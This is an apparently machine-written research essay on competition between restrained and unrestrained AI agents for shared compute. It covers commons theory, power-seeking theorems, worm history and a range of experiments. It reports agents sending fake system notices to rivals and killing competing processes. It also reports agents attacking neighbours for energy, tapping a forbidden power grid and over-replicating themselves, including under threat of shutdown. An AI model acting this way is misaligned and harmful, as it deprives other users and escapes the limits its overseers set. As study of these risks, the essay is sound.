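# Competition between restrained and unrestrained AI systems for shared resources

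## Restraint, shared resources and what counts as winning

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools and checks the result, often working for hours without human help. Many now share machines and networks with other agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put two agents on a cluster with two graphics processors. One agent, the incumbent, had already queued enough work to fill both processors until the booking ran out, so the newcomer would finish nothing unless the incumbent gave up a slot. Nobody had told either agent to share or to compete.

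An incumbent that keeps every slot breaks no rule and gets all its work done. One that gives some up is a restrained system, meaning an AI system that takes, copies itself or fights less than it could. An unrestrained system does these things as much as serves its goal. A system that holds back may lose resources, growth or wins. How much it loses depends a good deal on the kind of resource, and even more on whether success means finishing the work or finishing ahead of a rival.

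### Stocks that renew and capacity that does not keep

A shared resource is one that several agents draw on, where what one agent takes is no longer available to the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom set out the idea in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). She distinguished the resource system from the units people take from it. Many boats can use the same fishing ground, but a fish caught by one boat is unavailable to the rest. Her examples included the mainframe computer, whose users consume units of processor time.

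Some resources, such as fish stocks, renew themselves. Ostrom's condition for sustaining them is that average withdrawals must not exceed average replenishment. Fish left in the water today breed, so a boat that holds back can catch more next year, provided other boats do not take the fish it left. An overfished stock may never recover, whereas an hourly quota of requests to an online service refills by the same amount however heavily agents use it. If they use it up early, everyone is locked out until the next refill.

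Processors and bandwidth instead have a fixed capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority among the things AI-run devices compete for. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models such a resource as C units per time step, which N agents request without communicating with one another. Unused capacity does not carry over to the next step, so one agent's restraint helps only if another agent uses the capacity it leaves free.

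*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a small case of this waste. Nine agents could each send a job to service A, which had room for six, or to service B, which had room for two. When all nine picked A, six jobs finished and B sat idle, though a better split would have finished eight. Those agents were crowding rather than holding back, but a slot that an agent leaves free out of consideration is wasted in the same way if nobody else notices it.

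Overuse of a fixed capacity mostly causes congestion. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents polled the system 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Such congestion clears when the requests stop, but overuse of a non-renewable resource can cause lasting losses. Ostrom's example in *Reformulating the Commons* is oil, where an uncoordinated race to pump raises the cost of extraction and reduces the total that can be extracted.

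### What a system can hold back from, and why it does

The simplest kind of restraint is for an agent to limit how much it takes. A restrained assistant would book one restaurant table for its user, whereas a hypothetical assistant in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

A system can also hold back by making fewer copies of itself. Software is easy to copy, and each running copy uses memory and processor time, so even a program with modest needs can fill a machine if it makes enough copies. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* describes the same pressure among viruses that share a bacterial cell. A virus that uses up more of the cell leaves more direct offspring, but if they all do this, the cell dies sooner and they leave fewer offspring in total. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent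 systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure among their safety concerns.

An agent that takes few resources and makes no copies of itself can still cheat its rivals. On the two-processor cluster, newcomers running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sent incumbents ten fake system notices telling them to cancel their jobs. The incumbents generally recognized the deception. Anthropic observed worse behavior when it gave three copies of one model contradictory instructions for rewriting the same program. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes.

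Taking is not always clearly distinct from fighting. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents compete for one graphics processor, and an agent that finishes a stage of its work may move another agent to the front of the queue. Two agents that keep promoting each other can prevent the third from using the processor without forging or breaking anything.

Restraint also differs in whether it is chosen, trained in or imposed from outside. Incumbents on the cluster gave up between 16% and 34% of their jobs on average, depending on the model, and every job they released could still have finished. This is restraint by choice, or as close to it as a language model gets, since all its dispositions come from training, including those nobody intended. Trained-in restraint is the kind that developers intend. Hammond and colleagues point to learning agents designed with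 an aversion to unequal outcomes, which made them more cooperative in repeated games. Restraint imposed from outside works through quotas, permissions and orders. For instance, the cluster's scheduling software blocked all 153 attempts by one agent to cancel, hold or alter the other's jobs.

The source of a restraint matters in a contest because it determines which systems are restrained. A disposition, whether chosen or trained, restrains only the system that has it, while a permission on a shared machine restrains every user, so nobody falls behind by respecting it. An order to a single agent is weaker than either in one respect, because it works only to the extent that the agent obeys. But permissions require someone with authority over the machine. An organisation that runs every agent can cap each one's share, whereas the open internet, as Reid and colleagues note, has no central authority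 to do that.

### The tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma

*Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the classic account of why users ruin a resource they all need. In its example, a herdsman is deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. He would keep all the proceeds from the animal, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra overgrazing counts as −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. He therefore adds the animal. The other herdsmen reason the same way, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

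Hardin's tragedy of the commons occurs only when the pasture is full. He allows that open grazing can work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, and agents on a half-empty cluster likewise have nothing to compete for. The damage from adding an animal must also exceed the gain. On Hardin's figures, the two are roughly equal for the herdsmen as a group, who lose overall once the grass is so thin that another animal does more damage than it is worth.

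Theorists often write the same conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect and cannot make a binding agreement. In *Reflections on the commons* (1990), the opening chapter of her book, Ostrom gave these profits for two herders, where restraint means grazing half the number of animals that the meadow can feed:

| | B restrains itself | B grazes freely |
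|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 10, B 10 | A −1, B 11 |
| **A grazes freely** | A 11, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B restrains itself, A earns 10 by doing the same and 11 by grazing freely. If B grazes freely, A loses 1 by restraining itself and breaks even by grazing freely. A does better by grazing freely in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both graze freely and earn nothing when they could have earned 10 each.

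The trap depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (11 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (10), P is the punishment for mutual defection (0) and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (−1).

Ostrom described the game partly to warn against reading too much into it. The prisoners in the original story cannot change their situation because a prosecutor controls it, but herders and fishers often can change theirs. Some communities have managed a commons reasonably well over long periods. Hardin also looked to rules for a way out, recommending "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

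### How selection works

Hardin did not think conscience could replace rules, because selection would work against it. Selection happens wherever variants differ, copies resemble their originals, and some variants leave more copies than others, whether or not anyone intends the result. His example was a public appeal to have fewer children. People who ignore it leave more descendants, who tend to share their attitude, so after enough generations few people remain who would listen. He added that upbringing could pass on the attitude just as well as genes.

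Software fits this description easily. A copied program carries its settings with it, so inheritance is close to perfect. The program may copy itself, or people may copy the version they like and delete the others. A variant's fitness is the number of copies or successors it leaves, compared with other variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs determine fitness, so players that earn more reproduce faster.

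### Absolute and relative success

A system's absolute success is how much it obtains, and its relative success is how much it obtains compared with its rivals. One can rise while the other falls. For example, if a restrained program doubles in number every day and an unrestrained one triples, starting with one copy of each and with room for all, there are 1,024 restrained copies and 59,049 unrestrained ones after ten days. The restrained program has multiplied about a thousandfold, but its share of the population has fallen from half to less than 2%. When the machine is full, a program whose share falls also loses copies. If the machine had room for only 1,000 copies and the proportions were the same, about 17 would be restrained.

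The herders' table changes in a similar way if only the difference between their profits counts. Mutual restraint and mutual overgrazing both score 0, and a lone defector leads by 12. The 10 units that each herder earned through restraint, which were the whole reason for it, cancel out.

A competitor can even drive itself extinct by getting ahead of its rivals. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models microbes in a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrient. Cooperators make an enzyme that turns the nutrient into food, while cheaters eat the food and make no enzyme. Once a few cheaters appear, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters only falls, until too little enzyme remains and both kinds die out. *The stagnation paradox* makes a milder point, warning against assuming that natural selection always favours traits that help a population grow back after a setback.

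Whether absolute or relative success matters depends on what happens to the system afterwards. An agent with a job to do for its user needs absolute success, whatever its rival achieves. Relative success matters when a person or process compares systems to decide which to keep. The two can differ widely, as they do in the cluster example. The incumbent had six jobs of about 18 minutes each and the newcomer had six of about 3 minutes, so one of the incumbent's slots has room for roughly all of the newcomer's jobs. If the incumbent releases one slot, it finishes five jobs instead of six, and the newcomer finishes six instead of none. A user who could manage with five results has lost nothing that matters, and the cluster has completed eleven jobs instead of six. But if the owner keeps whichever agent finished more jobs and retires the other, the incumbent is retired because it gave up that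 slot. It would still be far ahead by processor time, so the outcome depends heavily on which measure the owner uses.

This leaves three questions about AI systems that share resources. Do agents use up or displace more than they need without being told to? How much does a system lose by holding back, in its own results and against its rivals? Can restrained systems keep their share once unrestrained ones arrive?

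## Whether AI agents take more than they need by default

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to take a second processor, even when its work fits on one. His example was a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The designers need not have made it want these things, because the robot cannot win games while switched off and can find better moves with more computing power. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

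The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that many final goals give a system reason to seek the same means, including self-preservation, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. Bostrom also thinks that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. If he is right about both, people could predict that such a system will seek resources without knowing what it will use them for.

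The thesis predicts that an agent on a shared machine will keep taking resources as long as they improve its chances of success. It may do so even when its job is modest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. The system can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may go on using resources to count and recount. A limited goal therefore limits what a system takes only if the system ignores small gains in certainty.

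### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, which consist of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total reward over time, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's, for some γ between 0 and 1.

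Take an agent that holds a processor on a shared machine and can either release it or keep it:

```
start --> release
start --> keep --> A
               --> B
               --> C
```

An agent can either release the processor permanently or keep it and move on to one of three permanent uses, A, B or C. If the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters, the agent should keep the processor whenever A, B or C has a higher reward than release.

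Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on release in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. Keeping the processor is thus optimal for three quarters of the assignments, purely because it leads to three of the four final states. Nothing in the example makes processors valuable.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s, which is roughly how well an optimal agent can do from there, on average across reward functions:

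POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s under an optimal policy, and R(s) is the reward of s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E averages over reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, release has a power of 1/2 and keep has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

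The general theorem requires a symmetry in which the futures that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of all the futures that the other leads to, as A, B and C include a copy of release. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Shutdown leads to a single final state and staying on usually leads to many, so most reward functions, counted this way, favour staying on.

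The theorem covers an agent that sees the whole state, knows what every action does and acts optimally, which describes a language model poorly. It also counts all relabellings equally, whereas developers choose goals on purpose. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing its jobs and then freeing the slot has picked one of the 6 assignments that favour release. The advantage also depends on the graph. If keeping the processor led only to A, release and A would each be best half the time. An agent whose work fits on one processor may not be able to reach any new outcomes with a second.

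### What survives Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much of Bostrom's list follows from rationality alone. He too supposes that an agent's basic desires are random. He finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no such lean towards the other items on the list, including acquiring resources. If desires are random, an agent is as likely to do better without the processor as with it.

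The argument from options still holds, because the bias Gallow finds towards keeping later choices open is close to the result from the processor graph. For most random goals, taking a resource makes sense when it lets the agent reach futures it otherwise couldn't. The bias he finds against leaving things to chance may matter more on a shared machine, where an extra copy of a service protects against failure. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The prediction that agents will reserve more of a cluster than they need is much more modest, and it could be true even if Gallow is right. But a language model's goals come from human writing, further training and its user's prompts rather than from random selection, so experiments are needed to find out what the models do.

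### Scarcity and plenty in simulated worlds

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models, mostly without giving them a goal. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Each agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by stepping onto a food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy with a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The instructions listed these options without recommending any.

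When food was plentiful, behavior varied by model. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had ample energy and the population had reached its cap of 60. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, shared often and attacked occasionally. In a run without a cap, GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied exponentially over 200 steps. They could reproduce under their instructions but weren't told to, and most did so soon after saving up the 150 units.

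Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami class them among the larger models and write that larger models are more aggressive.

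Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, more cleanly separated what agents took from what they needed. Four copies of one model each needed 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 units from a city grid. The instructions forbade using the grid and warned that it powered hospitals and homes. In the scarce version, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew exactly 2.5. In the version with plenty, each started with 30, more than twice what it needed.

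Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times at each level of scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B hardly ever drew from the grid. Agents running Qwen 2.5 72B drew from it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful. When it was plentiful, they took 197 units for a group that needed 50 and had started with 120, which is the clearest case of needless taking in any of these experiments. The models that left the grid alone almost never transferred power between agents, and fewer than half of their agents survived, although equal shares of the battery would have kept them all running.

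### Needless copies on a server cluster

An agent can also overuse a machine by filling it with copies of itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had agents act as an online service on a cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs as many copies of a program as its operator requests. When requests piled up and responses slowed, an agent could restore the service by starting more copies of itself. Three copies were enough, and they counted any trial with more as overuse. They ran 21 model configurations ten times each.

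Fourteen of the 21 configurations exceeded the limit at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their trials. Qwen 2.5 72B exceeded it in every trial and created 66 copies in ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 created only the two copies it needed in each trial. Seven configurations never exceeded the limit, but three of those never managed to create a copy, so their results are not evidence of restraint.

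In another version of the test, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service because the cluster was short of resources. An agent could keep the service running only by setting up a separate deployment, meaning a new group of copies that the process would leave alone. Some models changed a great deal between the two versions:

| Model | Overuse while balancing load | Overuse under threat of termination |
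|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the increases and conclude that pressure to survive can bring out aggressive copying. Across all 21 configurations, however, the rate rose in seven, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. The comparison is rough because, under threat, overuse also included setting up several deployments where one would do. Some of the low rates also reflect failure. Qwen 2.5 72B created copies in eight of ten trials under threat, but always inside the deployment that the process was shrinking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the termination test again with the same configurations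 and figures, so it does not count as a replication.

The threat also came with an order, which makes their effects hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues told the agents that their primary mission was to keep the service continuously available and that they must act if copies disappeared, so an agent that let the cluster reclaim its resources would have disobeyed.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of the threat. Zhang and colleagues forbade load-balancing agents from consuming any cluster resources, and in another version also told them that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the ban, two with the ban, and three with both the ban and the threat. One extra trial is far too small a difference to show that the threat overrode the ban. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created no copies under the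 ban, with or without the threat. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their own table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still created its usual two copies in all ten trials under the ban, which was no more than the job required but was forbidden.

### Flooded queues and killed processes

The agents that flooded the queue in Anthropic's test sent about 20,500 requests for every job that got through. According to Anthropic, this happened because agents with the same underlying model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. If one agent decides that frequent polling will get its jobs in, the others probably decide the same, and the crowding then gives each of them more reason to poll. Such a flood can arise even if every agent is only trying to finish its own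 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report the number of agents or runs, so the test shows that a flood can happen but not how often.

Killing a rival's process is harder to explain as crowding. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built five scenarios in which an agent could gain by harming a competitor. In one, an agent must train a classifier on a machine with about 200 megabytes of free memory while another program uses much of the rest. In another, the agent and an older program share a data service that accepts 60 requests a minute, and the agent can use up the whole allowance. They ran 20 versions of each scenario on 13 models.

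Qwen3.5-27B reportedly failed in 48% of cases across the five scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it, so the agent may well have done harm in a larger share of cases. In another example, printed only in part, Gemini 3 Pro listed the programs on the machine by memory use and killed competing programs to make room for its data.

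However, the instructions in that example presented shutting down others as a common way to compete for limited resources, and the user had ruled out working with a smaller sample of the data. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave without such encouragement. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-27B scored no more than 0.3 out of 1 for power-seeking, though it scored higher for self-preservation. These results fit better with an agent that responds to the pressure in a scenario than with one that seeks resources wherever it can.

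### Explanations that need no drive for resources

Much of this behavior could come from the wording of the instructions. When Masumori and Ikegami added the single sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it faded when the danger looked like a game. It seems at least as likely that the model was continuing the kind of story its instructions implied, because a stable drive for energy should not depend so heavily on one sentence. The exact word for killing mattered less, since milder phrases such as "attack and eliminate" produced similar behavior.

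Giving the agents a task also changed their behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami told them to fetch a treasure, but placed a poison zone across the path and warned them that it was deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed a starving neighbour in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time, as did GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o followed the instruction in only a third of trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the instruction to fetch the treasure had a stronger effect than whatever had led it to kill for energy.

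Missing information explains some of the needless copies. Zhang and colleagues did not tell the agents how many copies were enough, what a copy cost or whether anyone else was using the cluster. New copies also take time to start, so the load can still look too high after an agent has added enough. In one trial, Qwen3-8B added a copy, saw no improvement, reasoned that the copy might not be ready yet, and checked before adding more. With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model tended to jump to a larger number, such as five. It went over the limit in 50% of trials with reasoning and 70% without. The difference is only two trials, but Qwen3-32B showed the same difference in the same direction.

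Agents also behave differently when they can see someone else's need. For instance, the incumbents on the two-processor cluster gave up some of their jobs for a stranded newcomer. The agents in the battery study, however, did not act out of ignorance. Mohammadi and Yavari had told them that taking a larger share of the battery would leave less for others, and that the grid kept hospitals running.

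Training may matter as much as wording. Developers train agents largely on whether they complete tasks, which gives an agent little reason to avoid an extra copy that might help unless its score also counts the resources used. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the instructions defined the task as complete as soon as the service was healthy again. The researchers expected agents to remove surplus copies afterwards but didn't mention this in the instructions, so an agent could follow them exactly and leave the surplus running. An agent with a drive for resources would keep accumulating them after finishing its work, but these trials ended too early to detect that. The GPT-4.1-mini agents that sat still when they had plenty of energy are some evidence that this model lacks such a drive.

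Qwen's use of the grid is the hardest case for these explanations. An agent with 30 units still has 17 after 13 turns, so the simulation's low-power warning, issued below 5 units, never appeared. Mohammadi and Yavari did tell the agents to survive "by maintaining your personal power", which a model could read as an instruction to keep its power as high as possible. But the other models had the same instructions, and when models were compared in pairs at the same level of scarcity, about 84% of the pairs differed significantly in how often they used the grid. The wording may prompt the behavior, but some models are clearly more prone to it than others.

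### What "by default" can mean

If "by default" means without any goal, the main evidence is the Sugarscape trials, which suggest that only some models tend to take more than they need. Omohundro's sense of the term is more useful in practice because it draws attention to how much effort it takes to counteract the tendency.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested a simple remedy: adding a few sentences that told the agents they would feel guilty after using the grid, and satisfied and connected to the group after giving or receiving power. When power was plentiful, these sentences cut the share of turns Gemini 2.0 Flash spent tapping the grid from 47% to 5%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's share from 37% to 3%. Under scarcity, they cut Gemini's share from 69% to 16%, but Qwen's only from 60% to 40%. Taking without need nearly vanished in both models, but taking to survive was harder to remove, at least in Qwen.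 Instrumental reasoning would produce this pattern, since the taking that persisted most was the kind that served the agents' assigned goal.

For people who share machines with agents, "by default" mostly means what an agent does when its instructions name a job but don't mention costs or other users. The load-balancing trials come closest to testing this, and in two thirds of the configurations the agent took too much at least once. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and today's much more capable ones may be better at judging how many copies a job needs. Even with the older models, overuse wasn't necessary to get the work done. Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service in all ten trials with two new copies each time, and more copies would not have helped.

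## How self-replicating programs spread and displace each other

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, and the machines it can run on are its hosts. If the copies also copy themselves, even a slow replicator can fill thousands of hosts within weeks, whereas an agent that makes two copies and stops will never fill a large cluster. If each host has room for only one copy, hosts are a fixed shared resource, and a late arrival can only get in where another copy has lost its place.

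### Growth before and after the hosts fill up

Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate of r per day. While free hosts are easy to find, the number of copies N grows exponentially:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N(0) · e^(rt)

The doubling time is then constant, at 0.693/r days. A program that doubles every 6 days has an r of about 0.116.

Later, copies start trying hosts that already hold a copy. If there are K hosts and copies pick them at random, the chance of finding a free one is 1 − N/K. Multiplying the growth rate by that chance gives the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

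dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Suppose 100 copies are spreading among 2,000 hosts and double every 6 days at first. Without crowding, they would reach 1,000 copies in 20 days. With crowding, it takes about 25. Growing from 1,000 to 1,900 takes roughly another 25 days, and by then 19 of every 20 attempts to spread hit an occupied host.

Two programs that use the same K hosts slow each other down as well as themselves. With R copies of a restrained program and U copies of an unrestrained one, growing at rates r and u:

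dR/dt = rR(1 − (R + U)/K)

dU/dt = uU(1 − (R + U)/K)

Suppose the restrained program has 100 copies and doubles every 6 days, while the unrestrained one has a single copy and doubles every 3 days. If hosts never ran out, the two would have equal numbers of copies when 100 · 2^(t/6) = 2^(t/3), where t is in days. This would happen after about 40 days, with about 10,000 copies each. By day 60, the unrestrained program would have about ten times as many copies as the restrained one.

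The unrestrained program needs at least 20,000 hosts to overtake the restrained one. With fewer, every host is occupied while the restrained program is still ahead. The final numbers follow from u being twice r, which means that when the restrained population grows by some factor, the unrestrained one grows by the square of that factor in the same time.

| Hosts | Restrained copies when full | Unrestrained copies when full | Restrained share |
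|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,708 | 292 | 85% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 20% |

The restrained program has more copies in the bottom row than in the top row, but its share has fallen from 85% to 20%. The head start a program needs to end up with the majority depends on K. Against a single copy of a program that doubles twice as fast, it needs to start with more than √(K/2) copies.

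### Keeping hosts once they are full

In these equations neither program ever loses a host, so their shares stop changing once every machine is occupied. Real machines crash, and their owners reboot, clean and replace them. Suppose both programs lose 2% of their copies every day. The restrained program then needs about 17% of hosts to be free to replace its losses, while the unrestrained one needs only about 9%. The unrestrained program keeps growing until only 9% are free, which takes longer if the restrained program had a head start. At that point the restrained program replaces half of what it loses, so it shrinks by 1% a day and halves about every 69 days.

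The restrained program can make up for slow copying by losing fewer copies. Suppose it copies half as fast as its rival but loses 1% of its copies a day while the rival loses 2%. New copies then balance losses at the same level of crowding for both programs, and neither displaces the other. The long-run outcome depends on the ratio of each program's loss rate to its copying rate.

An unrestrained program may also take hosts that already run something else. In the 2,000-host case, it starts with 292 copies, and the restrained program holds the other 85% of hosts. If every unrestrained copy tries one random host a day, and one in ten attempts to evict a restrained copy succeeds, the two programs are level in about 18 days, even though there are no free hosts. The restrained program's larger share therefore protects it only while it can keep its rival off its hosts.

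A program can show restraint in how fast it copies itself, how readily it gives up a host, or whether it evicts other programs. The equations treat these separately. This helps with the historical cases, because people built "polite" programs that held back in one respect but not the others.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. John Shoch and Jon Hupp built some of the first at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and described them in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982). Each worm had segments running on several machines. If a segment disappeared, the others looked for an idle machine and started a replacement there. The worms were meant to use only idle machines and leave their disks alone, and each had a target number of segments.

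One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. In the morning they found machines crashed all over the building, and when people restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. They stopped the worm with an emergency measure they had built in, a message that made every segment of the worm quit. About 100 machines were left not running.

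This worm had no rival, so its case is little evidence of whether it could have held its hosts against one. It was designed to give up a host to anyone who sat down at the keyboard. The limit on its spread failed. That limit was part of the program, so an error in the program could remove it, while the stop message came from outside and was simple enough to work despite the error. The limit was like a disposition and the stop message like a permission on a shared machine, except that here the disposition could break during copying.

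### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray let programs compete inside a simulated computer called Tierra. He started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free memory. Copying sometimes introduced errors, which produced variants. When memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most mistakes.

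Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran the copying code of a longer program nearby, their host. They had less to copy and could reproduce sooner, so their r was higher, but only while there were hosts around them. As parasites crowded out the hosts, more parasites had no copying code within reach and failed to reproduce, which let the hosts recover.

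The original 80-instruction program carried a burden that parasites avoided, much like the enzyme-making microbes in the chemostat model, but it was hardly restrained. Unlike those microbes, Tierra's longer programs survived, by changing. Some became immune to the parasites. Others evolved a way to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves, and these drove the parasites out. Cooperative programs then appeared, which could reproduce only with similar neighbours, followed by even shorter cheaters that exploited the cooperation. No version kept its place permanently without adapting further.

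### Worms that repaired machines

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected at least 100,000 Windows computers. A week later another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same security flaw. Apparently meant to help, it removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004.

Welchia was restrained in what it did to a machine and how long it stayed, but it searched for new machines without restraint. Its search traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Welchia displaced Blaster on many computers, but *The Blaster Worm: Then and Now* (Bailey et al., 2005) reported that Blaster was still around two years later, despite Welchia and Microsoft's cleanup tool. Because Welchia removed itself on a fixed date, it could not defend machines after that, and only those it had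 repaired stayed closed to Blaster.

Hajime lasted longer against its rival, Mirai. Starting in August 2016, Mirai took over home routers and cameras and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) reports that Mirai initially doubled in size about every 75 minutes and peaked at about 600,000 devices. Hajime appeared on the same kinds of device in October 2016. It blocked the routes Mirai used to infect them, carried no code for attacking websites, and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems.

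In April 2017 the security company Symantec estimated that Hajime held tens of thousands of devices, while Kaspersky counted nearly 300,000. The two companies measured differently, but either figure is substantial for a program that had been competing with Mirai for half a year. Hajime never eliminated Mirai. Both programs existed only in a device's working memory, so a restart erased them and left the device open to whichever found it first. Symantec pointed out that a device could belong to Mirai one day and to Hajime after its next restart. This resembles the model with daily losses, in which a program must keep recapturing hosts to maintain its share.

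Hajime probably did well because refraining from attacking websites didn't limit its spread. It still copied itself as widely as it could and shut its rival out, and attacking websites wouldn't have gained it any hosts. Hajime and Welchia both copied themselves onto machines without the owners' permission, and a program that needed permission would have spread far more slowly.

### Core War with a language model

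Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a simple version of this contest. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one block of simulated memory and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can copy itself, overwrite a rival or hide, and the last one running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. In each round, the model generated and modified programs until it had one that did well against the winners of all earlier rounds. That program then joined the opponents for the next round. Over many rounds, the warriors got better against human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. Separate runs also converged on similar behavior.

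This is evidence that a language model can drive an arms race between programs, and that the race tends to favor general strategies over tricks aimed at one opponent. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because Core War scores programs only on surviving against rivals in a memory of fixed size, so a program would gain nothing by leaving memory free for others.

### What language models can copy so far

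A worm such as Blaster is a small file that repeats one fixed procedure. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and needs enough memory and computing power to run them. To replicate, it has to reach another machine, move or download the weights, get them running there, and start an agent that can do the same. The agents that made needless copies on a server cluster skipped most of these steps, because they already controlled the cluster and the software did the copying.

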